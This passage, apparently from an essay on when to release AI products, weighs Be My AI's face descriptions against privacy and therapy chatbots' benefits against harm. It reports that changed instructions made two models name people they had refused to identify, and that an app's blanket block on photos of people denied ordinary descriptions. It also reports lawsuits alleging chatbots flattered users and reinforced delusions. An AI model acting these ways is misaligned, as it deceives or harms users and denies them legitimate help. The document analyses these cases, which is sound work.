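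Some conditions, such as ALS, are bad for the people who have them on any of these views. Accommodations such as ramps don't stop the paralysis, and an early death is not a mere difference. Some people with ALS rate their lives as good, but they may still badly want a drug that slows the disease. A patient who will die at forty-five also has a claim to priority because her life will be short, even if her quality of life is scored highly.

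So two people who both lose from a delay can have different complaints. The ALS patient can complain that she may lose years of life by waiting, and Salisbury that he still doesn't have what most people take for granted. Someone with ALS who needs an AI voice to go on talking to her family can make both complaints.

### A right to equal access

A welfare weight and a right to equal access can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose an AI information service is ready for 10,000 users, each of whom would gain 0.01 healthy years a month from it. However, it doesn't work with the screen readers that 50 blind customers use. Fixing this would take a week and would give each blind customer 0.002 healthy years a month for the next five years.

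- The delay loses 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 25 healthy years.
- The repair gains 50 × 0.002 × 60 = 6 healthy years.

A prioritarian should wait for the repair only if the blind customers' gains count for more than four times as much as other people's. That is a very high weight, particularly if some of the blind customers are well off. But if they have a right to equal access, the company should make the service accessible however small their gain is, whether they are rich and happy or poor, and whether there are 5 of them or 50.

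In practice such rights have limits. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires businesses to make reasonable changes for disabled customers, but not changes that would fundamentally alter the service. A business may also refuse a service to someone who would pose a direct threat to others' health or safety. A week's delay is probably reasonable but two years might not be, so the size of the burden still affects the decision even though the size of the benefit does not. If the phone line is good enough, the company could also release the service at once and let blind customers phone a person until the repair is ready.

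A right of this kind is better suited to deciding what a product must include than when to release it. If nobody in a city can use driverless taxis, blind people have equal access to them. Their access to transport as a whole is still unequal, but the city could remedy that by stopping drivers from refusing guide dogs or by running better paratransit. The right supports quick release only if other remedies have failed or would take longer. It gives wheelchair users a stronger complaint once taxis arrive that they can't board, and it doesn't entitle anyone to put road workers in danger.

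## Describing faces to blind people and the privacy of those described

A right to equal access is harder to apply when the information a blind person lacks is about somebody else. Sighted people look at strangers' faces all day without asking permission. An AI model can describe those faces to a blind person, but it may also be able to name the strangers, who may not want it to. In 2023 OpenAI and Be My Eyes, a Danish company with an app for blind people, had to decide how much description and identification to allow.

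### A test that grew from 200 people to 16,000

The Be My Eyes app originally connected blind people with sighted volunteers, who might identify a product or help someone find their way through an airport. By July 2023 it had more than half a million blind and low-vision users and 6.7 million volunteers, and over 90% of calls succeeded. Buckley (2024), the company's chief executive, said in the speech *Artificial Intelligence Directed by the Blind* that some people still avoided calling because they did not want a stranger to see their messy kitchen or thought somebody else might need the volunteer more.

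An AI describer avoids both problems. The user takes a photo, hears a description and can ask follow-up questions. Be My Eyes employees began testing one in February 2023, and OpenAI's *Be My Eyes* predicted that users would have it within weeks. The general release, under the name Be My AI, did not begin until late September.

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, says that nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the tool between March and early August. By September there were 16,000 testers, who together asked for an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

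Starting small let testers find faults before half a million people relied on the tool. For one tester, it described a dish that was not on the menu. Such errors became rarer and less serious during the test, so the wait made the product safer. Be My Eyes still warned people not to use it for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the street. Users who doubted an answer could switch to a volunteer.

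Jonathan Mosen, a blind man who ran an employment agency in New Zealand, was one of the early testers. From a single photo of a hotel bathroom, he learned which dispenser held shampoo and which held shower gel. He could also ask what shoes a woman was wearing in a selfie she had posted. Partway through the test, the app stopped describing people's faces and said they had been obscured for privacy reasons.

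### OpenAI's reasons and Mosen's objection

Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, explained the decision in a New York Times story that Deccan Herald carried in July 2023. The model could identify some people from their faces, mainly public figures. It recognised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not other employees. It could also misidentify people who were only slightly famous.

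The law was another concern. Illinois and European countries require companies to get people's consent before using biometric information such as a faceprint, a digital record of the features that distinguish one face from another. Illinois also lets people sue for violations. A blind user could hardly collect this consent for OpenAI, because she would have to ask everyone in the picture, and she may not know who is in it until the app describes it.

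OpenAI also worried that the model would make inappropriate guesses about someone's gender or emotional state. Early versions sometimes relied on stereotypes. For example, when testers asked for advice for a woman in a picture, the model focused on her weight. A blind listener cannot check the model's guesses by looking, so a mistake about a stranger could easily influence how the listener treats that person.

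On his podcast, Living Blindfully, Mosen said he wanted the same access to information as a sighted person. He did not expect the app to name anyone except major celebrities such as Barack Obama, but he wanted to know what people looked like, which a sighted person can see at a glance. He accepted that safeguards were necessary and asked OpenAI to be open about how long it kept people's pictures.

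Mosen's objection is strong because volunteers could already describe any face to a blind caller, and the person in the picture had no say in it. But a volunteer sees a picture briefly, while a company may be able to store millions and search them later. This is a better reason to limit what the company keeps than to limit what it describes. Blind users also have an interest in such limits. In a 2023 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), almost half of the participants had tried Be My AI and nearly all of those said something good about it, but one would not use it for work because of how it might handle data.

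### Eleven days in September

Be My Eyes briefly resumed describing faces around September 8, 2023, according to users' comments on *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer* (2023), a page on AppleVis, a website for blind people who use Apple products. On September 11, the app began rejecting any photo that included a person. One man had enjoyed hearing a description of a portrait of his nephew holding a dog, but when he tried the same picture again, he got only a notice about sensitive content.

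This restriction went much further than privacy required. Peggy Kern, a listener to Living Blindfully, took a selfie to find out how the app would describe her outfit. The app would not describe it, even though Kern was the only person in the picture and had obviously consented. Another user could not get a description of a funnel cake, apparently because she was in the photo holding it. A newly married man found that the app had blocked his wedding photos, and he felt shut out of conversations about them. He wrote on AppleVis that his sighted wife could have described them, but it was "not the same thing".

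Mosen told his listeners that OpenAI restricted face descriptions because of Illinois. He understood that the company was considering a location check so that it could withhold them only from people in that state, but he pointed out that blind people in Illinois needed them too. A listener in Malaysia called the restriction paternalistic, but OpenAI meant it mostly to protect the people in the pictures. The complaint would be fair if the rule were meant to protect blind people from what they might hear.

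Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (September 18, 2023) distinguished between describing a face and identifying a person. The company said that identification raised complicated legal issues that would take longer to resolve, but that its users were asking only for basic descriptions. Without these, they could not check their own appearance or enjoy family photos.

Face descriptions returned the next morning. David Redmond, writing for the charity Vision Ireland, noticed that Be My Eyes had updated its privacy policy shortly beforehand. When he asked Buckley about the update, Buckley would confirm only that the feature was working, so the public never learned exactly what had changed.

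A week later Be My Eyes started offering the tool to everyone with an iPhone. Lane (2023) announced the release on AppleVis in *Exciting news! Be My Eyes is going live with Be My AI*, and another user explained that the company would add about 10% of its users each day to avoid overloading the system. Living Blindfully's *Episode 251* confirmed that the released version recognised faces again.

### Where developers have drawn the line

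In its system card, OpenAI said it was designing ways for Be My Eyes to describe people's features without naming them. In OpenAI's own tests, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone. OpenAI also trained it not to say whether two photos showed the same person, and not to answer questions about race, age or personality.

The line is less clear in practice. After the feature returned, the app described the person in one of Redmond's photos as a "young man", a guess about both age and gender. It had also once given him somebody's name without his asking. A description that avoided all such guesses would be of little use, but a developer can still allow words like "smiling" and forbid words like "untrustworthy".

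Developers still differ on whether their models name people in images. Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, says that Claude refuses to do so. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* lists ten limitations of the feature but does not mention faces. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash readily named Barack Obama and Mark Zuckerberg from photos. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused, though changing their instructions was enough to make both give the names.

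These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may be harder to persuade. But the example shows that a model that refuses to identify people may still be able to do so. None of the models named a man who was not well known, so at that time obscurity probably protected private people more than any refusal did.

OpenAI's system card asks whether blind people should get special consideration on such questions. An exemption for them would work well for descriptions but would be risky for naming strangers. Anyone could claim to be blind unless the app required proof, and requiring proof would further burden blind people.

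### Many small gains against one large loss

Suppose an app that named strangers would give each of 500,000 blind users 0.0005 healthy years annually, or just over four hours, for a total of 250 healthy years. Suppose it would also help five violent people a year find someone who was hiding from them and whom they would not have found with existing face-search tools such as PimEyes. If each victim lost 20 healthy years, the total loss would be 100 healthy years, so adding up the gains and losses favours the app.

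Many people would find that conclusion disturbing, because it accepts a large loss to each victim in exchange for a small gain to each user. The multiplier k for harm to bystanders would reverse it only if k were above 2.5, and however large k is, the app would pass again with enough users.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of addition. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) he defends contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so we compare the strongest individual objection on each side, and many people's small objections do not add up to a large one.

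Scanlon's best-known example is Jones, a worker at a television station who is trapped under equipment that keeps giving him painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer's disappointment is anywhere near as bad as Jones's pain.

By this reasoning, one victim's loss of 20 years outweighs any single user's gain of four hours, so the developer should not release an app that names strangers. With descriptions, however, the worst result for the person in the picture is usually something like Redmond's experience of hearing that someone's hair was messy. People who can't follow a conversation about their own wedding, or who have never known what their children look like, have stronger complaints. Descriptions are therefore acceptable whether we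 add up the gains and losses or compare individuals.

Contractualism also has difficulty weighing the number of people affected. If a developer must choose between two people losing their sight and one person losing hers, the number seems to matter, and Scanlon allows it to break a tie between equally serious complaints. The right choice is less clear when the complaints are close but unequal, such as one person losing her sight and a thousand losing most of theirs.

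A few blind people might also have a very strong reason to want names. A blind woman hiding from a violent former husband would want to know if he was the man standing at the bus stop. Her complaint against a ban is as serious as the complaint of a sighted woman whom the app would expose. But her app would only need to recognise him, without naming anyone else at the stop.

### Judging a risk beforehand or afterwards

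The comparison above gave each victim a complaint worth 20 years. But when the developer decides, nobody knows who the five victims will be, and each person faces only a small chance of becoming one. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a complaint by that chance or by the harm that eventually happens.

Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if we know somebody will suffer a harm, that person's complaint should count in full even though we cannot yet say who it is. But this seems to forbid much of ordinary life. Flying on holiday, for example, seems hard to justify, because aeroplanes occasionally crash and kill people on the ground, and being killed is far worse than having to take a train.

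Johann Frick defends judging the risk beforehand in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would leave 999 in every 1,000 unharmed, but the remaining child would die. If we judge the choice afterwards, a dead child has a much stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg, which favours the first vaccine. Frick prefers the second because it gives every child the better prospect, and anyone choosing for a single child would probably pick it.

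On Frick's view, the app that names strangers looks much better at first. If the risk is spread evenly over a country of 330 million people, then with five victims a year each person loses about ten seconds of healthy life on average, far less than the four hours a blind user gains.

But the risk is not spread evenly. Suppose it all falls on 50,000 people who are hiding from someone violent. Each would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 20 healthy years, an average loss of 0.002 years, or about 17 hours. That is four times what a blind user gains, so the people in hiding have the stronger complaint even before anyone is hurt. A developer that judges the risk beforehand can justify the app only by ignoring what it could easily find out about who is in danger.

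Frick adds that when a policy unfolds in stages, each stage has to be justifiable to everyone, given what is known by then. A lottery that picked a few people for fatal medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects before the draw, but it would still be wrong to kill the people it picked. If a woman warns the developer that a stalker is searching for her, the developer can no longer treat her as one of millions who face a tiny risk, and it should stop naming her.

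Google already lets celebrities opt out of its face recognition, and OpenAI considered doing the same. But to let a private person opt out, a company would probably have to keep a record of her face so that it could recognise her and withhold her name. A developer that never names private people does not need such a record.

The choice between Reibetanz's view and Frick's makes little difference to describing faces, because the person described usually has little to lose, provided the company doesn't keep the picture for other purposes.

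### Taking a fair share of the risk

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the position that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. He allows exceptions because almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) he argues that others may expose a person to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. In the usual example, drivers endanger each other, but all of them can travel.

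This rule requires more than a large total benefit, but it does not require everyone's individual consent, because that would let one person veto almost anything. Safe driverless cars benefit pedestrians by lowering their risk. A stranger in a blind person's photo gets no such benefit from the photo itself, so any fair exchange has to benefit them in some other way.

People who go out in public let others see them, and in return they can see others. Blind people are seen without being able to see others, so describing faces to them makes this exchange fairer. The only new demand on the people described is that a company's computers process their picture.

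Naming strangers goes beyond that arrangement, because a sighted person recognises only faces she already knows and cannot learn the name of everybody in a train carriage by looking around. An app that could do this would introduce a new risk. The risk would be greatest for people who are hiding, and they would gain little from the app. They might go blind and want it one day, but that possibility is poor compensation for a person who may be attacked next month.

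Mosen asked for roughly what a sighted person could learn from a glance, which closely fits Hansson's rule. That standard would also let an app recognise a blind user's friends and colleagues, as sighted people do all the time. Friends and colleagues could give permission in advance, unlike strangers in a crowd.

Redmond compares the dispute to taking a guide dog in a taxi, where the law has long put the blind passenger's rights ahead of the driver's objections to animals. He leaves open whether faces should be treated the same way. The comparison works well for descriptions, which usually burden a stranger less than a dog burdens a reluctant driver, but not for names, which expose the stranger to being tracked down, a risk the driver doesn't face.

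### A narrower feature and the cost of arriving at it

If face descriptions are worth 0.001 healthy years annually to each of the 500,000 users, their total annual benefit is 500 healthy years. Naming strangers would add another 250 and cause nearly all the harm. Descriptions alone would therefore deliver two-thirds of the benefit with very little of the risk. Recognising friends who have agreed to it could supply much of the rest without a general ability to name people, such as the NameTag feature Meta has worked on for its smart glasses.

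Before deciding to withhold a product, a developer should ask which part of it creates the danger and whether the people with most to gain need that part. For Be My AI, the answer was fairly clear by July 2023, when Mosen said he did not need strangers' names, but face descriptions did not return for good until September 19.

Blind testers went without descriptions because of that delay. At 25,000 requests a day, they asked for about 200,000 descriptions during the eight days when the app rejected photos of people. If a quarter of the photos they sent had people in them, the app turned down about 50,000 requests. OpenAI could have avoided many of these refusals by continuing to obscure faces and describe the rest of the picture, as it had done in the summer.

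People outside the test could have lost much more than the testers. If the whole tool was worth 0.001 healthy years a month to each user, taking it away from all 16,000 testers for eight days would have lost them about four healthy years in total. Making the other 484,000 users wait one more week would have lost them more than 100. But the dispute over faces may not have delayed the release at all. AppleVis had reported in May that it would come around late September, and it did.

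The testers also lost some confidence in the tool. One wrote that if face descriptions disappeared again, he would stop using the app for photos of people. The newly married man got his descriptions back and understood why one wedding photo had the caption "Wow!", but he was nervous about how easily he could lose them again.

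## When the people who gain most are also the people most at risk

In the dispute over face descriptions, blind people stood to gain and the strangers in their photos bore most of the risk. With mental health chatbots, the people who stand to gain often bear the risk too. A depressed teenager who can't find a therapist may have more to gain from a chatbot than most users, but she may also be more likely to be harmed by it, so her vulnerability is a reason both to release the product quickly and to delay it.

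### What therapy chatbots have achieved in trials

Nicholas Jacobson, who helped develop the chatbot Therabot at Dartmouth College, says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone for every available mental health provider (Dartmouth, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, 2025). For many of these patients, the alternative to a chatbot is no treatment.

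*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *NEJM AI*, March 2025) reports a trial of Therabot, which uses generative AI to hold open-ended conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). CBT teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The Dartmouth team used online advertisements to recruit 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The team gave 106 of them Therabot at once and made the other 104 wait eight weeks.

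Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that after four weeks, depression scores on a scale from 0 to 27 had fallen by 6.13 points among Therabot users and by 2.63 among people on the waiting list. More than 40% of the users' improvement would therefore probably have happened without the chatbot. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives a more flattering figure, an average fall of 51% in depressive symptoms, without subtracting the improvement among those waiting.

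People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which may make them feel worse and the treatment look better. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that in November the agency's outside advisers doubted that waiting lists were ideal for testing such products. But someone who would otherwise spend months waiting for a therapist is in the same position as the comparison group, so the trial roughly measures what she would gain from the product.

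A larger trial in 2026 compared a chatbot called Kai with group therapy and a waiting list among 995 distressed university students. ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that after twelve weeks, anxiety scores had fallen by 2.17 points more with Kai than with group therapy, and by 2.15 points more than on the waiting list. Group therapy's effect on anxiety therefore barely differed from the waiting list's, which makes Kai's advantage over it less impressive.

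*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools earlier trials of CBT chatbots. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations, a moderate effect, in ten studies with 1,301 participants, but had no significant effect on anxiety in eight studies with 1,161 participants. The evidence that chatbots help with anxiety therefore comes mainly from Kai.

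### Supervised tools and general chatbots

During the Therabot trial, staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and they corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. At the same rate, staff for a service with a million users would have to step in over safety about 140,000 times. Kai alerted a human support team, on call day and night, when it detected signs of acute distress, according to EurekAlert! (2026). Both trials therefore tested a chatbot together with the people watching it. Therabot's developers warn that generative AI can be dangerous in a crisis without clinicians' oversight.

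The ordinary benefits may not depend on a special product. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. Both chatbots reduced depression more than assessments alone, with no significant difference between them. With about 60 people in each group, though, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference.

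Small trials are worse still at detecting rare harm. If a chatbot gravely harmed 1% of its users, a trial with 106 users would have a 34% chance of including none of them. If it harmed one in a thousand, the chance would be 90%. The trials also lasted weeks, while the people now suing chatbot companies often describe conversations that went on for months.

### What the lawsuits allege and what is established

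In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had been diagnosed as a child with mild Asperger's syndrome, a form of autism. Garcia alleged that he had become deeply attached to a chatbot that acted as his lover. That December, the parents of an autistic 17-year-old alleged in a Texas suit that Character.AI's chatbots had encouraged him to harm himself. They also said that when he complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot expressed sympathy with children who kill their parents.

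OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, who killed himself at 16, allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI answered that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Jacob Irwin, an autistic man in Wisconsin, alleges that he needed hospital treatment for mania after ChatGPT persuaded him that he had made a breakthrough in physics.

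An autistic teenager who finds other teenagers exhausting can talk to a chatbot about a favourite subject for as long as they like, and a clumsy remark won't cause offence. That may be a great comfort, and it may also make the chatbot hard to stop using. But a handful of lawsuits can't show that autistic users are at higher risk than others, because nobody knows how many autistic people use the same products without trouble.

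On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that there are now dozens of private suits, and that Florida and British Columbia had already sued. OpenAI says it has built parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users.

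The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so the outcome will depend largely on whether OpenAI misled people about safety. They want penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims. Character.AI and Google, which had close ties to Character.AI, agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others, so those cases will not establish what caused the deaths.

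OpenAI has acknowledged some of the faults in its models. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. That August it said its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which distressed people are likely to have.

We don't know whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. About 800 million people used ChatGPT each week in October 2025, and OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million, had conversations that showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 70,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide every year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's risk. Many would leave behind distressing conversations, some of which would appear to have caused their deaths.

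Users' accounts of being saved by a chatbot have the same weakness. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and reported in 2024 that 30 of them said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died. But most of the students were lonely, so they were much like the people in the lawsuits.

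A company could introduce a new safeguard for some users before others and compare how many in each group later needed emergency care. It would need users' permission to link their records, but it would learn far more than it could from individual tragedies.

### When the 1% can be found beforehand

Suppose 100,000 people would use a therapy chatbot for a year. It gives 90% of them an extra 0.01 healthy years each and makes no difference to 9%. It harms the other 1%, who lose 1.5 healthy years each on average, because a few die and others have a long breakdown. Users gain 900 healthy years in total and lose 1,500, so if nobody can tell which users the chatbot would harm, the company should not release it.

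Now suppose a questionnaire could identify 80% of the people the chatbot would harm, while wrongly turning away 10% of everyone else.

| Policy | Healthy years gained | Healthy years lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 900 | 1,500 | −600 |
| Withhold from everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release with the questionnaire | 810 | 300 | +510 |

The questionnaire makes release the best option. It doesn't have to be perfect, but it does have to be informative, because turning away half of the users at random would halve both the benefit and the harm, and the net result would still be negative.

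Even this fairly good questionnaire is wrong about most of the people it excludes. It turns away 10,700 people, of whom only 800 would have come to harm. The others lose a small benefit and learn that a company considers them too fragile for its product. A false alarm wastes only a few seconds if the app responds by showing a helpline number, but it takes away the whole benefit if the app closes the account. A company should therefore want much better evidence before closing an account.

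The example also assumes that people who need the chatbot most gain no more than anyone else. Suppose all 1,000 people at risk belong to a group of 10,000 with severe depression, and nobody can tell them from the other 9,000. If those 9,000 gain 0.1 healthy years each, the group gains 900 and loses 1,500, so the company should exclude it. If they gain 0.2 each, the group gains 1,800 and should be allowed in, because excluding everyone with severe depression would protect a tenth of the group but deny the rest a larger total benefit.

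Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, criticise rules based on vulnerable groups. Someone who is well in January may be vulnerable in March after a divorce or a lost job, and a list of groups would miss her. They propose that chatbots respond to what is happening in a conversation, such as a growing delusion or a user who is giving up friends for the chatbot. They still treat group membership as one piece of evidence. It matters most for children, whose risks may not show in what they type.

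This is a sensible way to reduce errors, because the system can keep updating its assessment instead of relying on one questionnaire. It also requires a company to closely monitor its users' emotional lives, and a chatbot that has been reinforcing a user's delusion may be bad at detecting it.

### What people use after a ban or a closure

Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for paperwork and some other supporting tasks, but the AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Violators can be fined up to $10,000. The law does not cover self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

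Slingshot AI stopped offering its therapy app, Ash, in Illinois. That September, the Associated Press reported that people there who tried to download Ash saw a message in which the company complained that the law left unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. The complaint was self-interested but reasonable, since somebody in Illinois can no longer use Ash but can still tell ChatGPT about her depression. The law's ban on therapeutic conversations seems to cover even a service like Therabot, whose staff watch for emergencies.

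The law is easier to justify as a rule against misleading people. A user who believes an app is equivalent to a licensed therapist may stop looking for a human one. Illinois could have prevented most of this harm by forbidding companies to claim that equivalence, while still allowing supervised chatbots.

The Woebot app, a CBT chatbot that used lines staff had written in advance, shut down on June 30, 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation (Aguilar, 2025). STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025) reports that she also said AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it.

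The FDA did not order Woebot's closure. The app had been available without a prescription since 2017, and in 2021 the agency gave a related product for postpartum depression a breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed up review. Woebot also had to compete with chatbots that could talk freely about anything. As with practolol, it is hard to say how much of the loss came from the regulator and how much from the company's commercial position.

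When the Woebot app shut down, its users lost an unusually safe product. Woebot could be dull, but it was unlikely to make up a dangerous reply. It had special content for teenagers on bullying and body image, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). For many of those teenagers, the most convenient replacement was probably a general chatbot. The company gave about two months' notice, so people who relied on the app had some time to find other help.

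Joe Braidwood closed his own therapy chatbot, Yara, in 2025 because he decided it was too risky. He wrote that when someone in crisis reaches out, AI becomes "Not just inadequate. Dangerous" (Behavioral Health Business, *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns*, 2025). Closing Yara prevented harm only to the extent that its users turned to something safer.

Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. This probably protected some of them, but a lonely teenager who had spent hours a day with a companion lost it within weeks. That teenager could also open an account elsewhere with a false birth date. Adults can also lose access if a company fails financially, and Futurism reported in October 2026 that Character.AI had declared bankruptcy.

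Xu and colleagues argue that people denied emotional conversation on regulated services move to unregulated ones. They don't measure how many do, but if enough people move, a ban can do more harm than good. Suppose a general chatbot helps 90% of its users slightly, as the therapy chatbot does, but gravely harms 2% instead of 1%. If all 100,000 people used it, the net loss would be 2,100 healthy years, compared with 600 for the therapy chatbot. Withholding the therapy chatbot from everyone would then do more harm than releasing it if more than about 29% of them used the general one instead.

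A questionnaire also prevents no harm if all 800 people it correctly excludes go to a general chatbot that harms them just as badly. It needs to direct them to a person, such as a crisis counsellor or a therapist with an open appointment.

### The FDA in 2026

By September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. General chatbots are outside its authority. A company therefore needs the agency's permission if it claims to treat depression, but not if it only lets people discuss their depression. Strict requirements for companies that claim to offer treatment encourage them to drop the claim.

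The FDA has been moving slowly. In November 2025 it asked its advisers about a prescription chatbot for depression, and then about one that would diagnose and treat people without a clinician. The advisers seemed shocked and sometimes speechless, according to RAPS's *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots*. They were more comfortable with chatbots treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression.

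In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Among other things, the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper does not propose a policy change. The paper drew more than 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

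Some patients can already get such a tool through a pilot called TEMPO. It lets selected companies offer certain Medicare patients devices that the FDA has not authorised, while collecting data on the results. One of the companies, Limbic, provides 20-minute CBT sessions by telephone with an AI voice. Clinicians review each patient's progress, receive safety alerts during calls and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. The service works on a landline, so it can reach older people who have no smartphone or reliable internet.

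The pilot resembles the parallel track for AIDS drugs, except that it excludes many of the sickest patients, who were among those the parallel track was meant to help. MedTech Dive reports that an app from SonderMind, another participant, is not for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. Excluding them is a reasonable way to start, given what the lawsuits allege, but they can still use ChatGPT.

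### When adults may accept the risk themselves

Protecting people by stopping them from taking a risk is paternalism. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considers a man about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks a passer-by may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. Once he knows the danger, he may decide for himself. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later called this kind of interference soft paternalism, since it only stops people from doing what they haven't really chosen. Hard paternalism overrides an informed, voluntary choice.

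Depression does not usually make someone unable to choose. In 1995 Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum reported that even among people depressed enough to be in hospital, only about a quarter did poorly on at least one test of their ability to make treatment decisions, compared with about half of hospital patients with schizophrenia. A ban for everyone diagnosed with depression would therefore be hard paternalism towards most of them.

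Adults in distress may choose badly, as ALS patients arguably did when they pressed for a drug that failed, but the choice is still theirs if they know the risk. If OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's dangers, as the states allege, its users were in the position of the man who hasn't heard about the bridge. Patients in the TEMPO pilot must give enhanced consent, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*. A general chatbot could likewise explain its known faults to anyone who starts using it for emotional support.

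Consent at the start may not be enough, because a chatbot can affect the user's judgement. A man may understand in January that chatbots sometimes flatter people, and by March believe one that tells him he is a genius. Some psychiatric patients deal with a similar problem by writing an advance directive while they are well, saying how they want to be treated in a crisis. A chatbot could similarly let a user name a friend for it to contact if he stops sleeping or starts talking about secret messages. Following his instructions would respect his choice more than a ban would.

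Children can't accept such a risk on their own, so a company has to meet a higher standard for them. Adults can't accept a risk on behalf of others, either. If a chatbot helps somebody plan an attack, the victims are bystanders, and the user's consent doesn't justify the harm to them.

### Protecting people out of the evidence

When people are excluded from a drug's trials, they can't make an informed choice about taking it later, because nobody knows how it affects people like them. In 1977, with thalidomide still in mind, the FDA advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of early drug trials, even those who used contraception or had no male partner. The agency reversed the policy in 1993, but companies still routinely left out pregnant women.

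In 2020 the main trials of COVID-19 vaccines excluded pregnant women. When the vaccines arrived, pregnant women had a higher risk of severe illness than other women of their age but no trial results on whether vaccination was safe for them, and many waited. NHS England said in October 2021 that nearly one in five of its most critically ill COVID-19 patients in the preceding months had been unvaccinated pregnant women. Studies of women who did get vaccinated while pregnant were reassuring. The exclusion had protected a small number of volunteers from a risk, but millions of other women had to decide without trial evidence.

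Psychiatric research has long had the same gap. Stephen Wisniewski and colleagues found in 2009 that only 22% of the patients in a large American study of depression would have qualified for a typical drug trial. Trials of chatbots could easily exclude suicidal and psychotic patients in the same way. They could also miss autistic people, more because nobody thinks to look at them separately than because anyone deliberately excludes them. Ruttenberg (2026) points out in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices* that the agency's discussion paper does not mention neurodivergent users.

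Letting suicidal adults volunteer is in one way easier to justify than letting pregnant women volunteer, because there is usually no third person's safety to consider. But a chatbot's mistake could kill a volunteer within hours, before anybody notices a pattern. Researchers could begin with people who have recently left hospital after a suicidal crisis, when the risk is high and follow-up care is often limited. Everyone in the trial would get the usual care and a clinician's telephone number, and half would also get a chatbot, with staff watching every conversation. If the chatbot group did worse, the researchers could stop the trial after a few dozen people, far fewer than the number of suicidal people who confide in an untested chatbot every day.

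## Who speaks for the people who would benefit

Few of the people with the most to gain or lose from an AI product have any say in its release. Companies, campaigners and researchers usually speak for them, and often have interests of their own. For example, the company developing face recognition for smart glasses and critics of the technology have both appealed to the interests of disabled people.

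### Meta's NameTag

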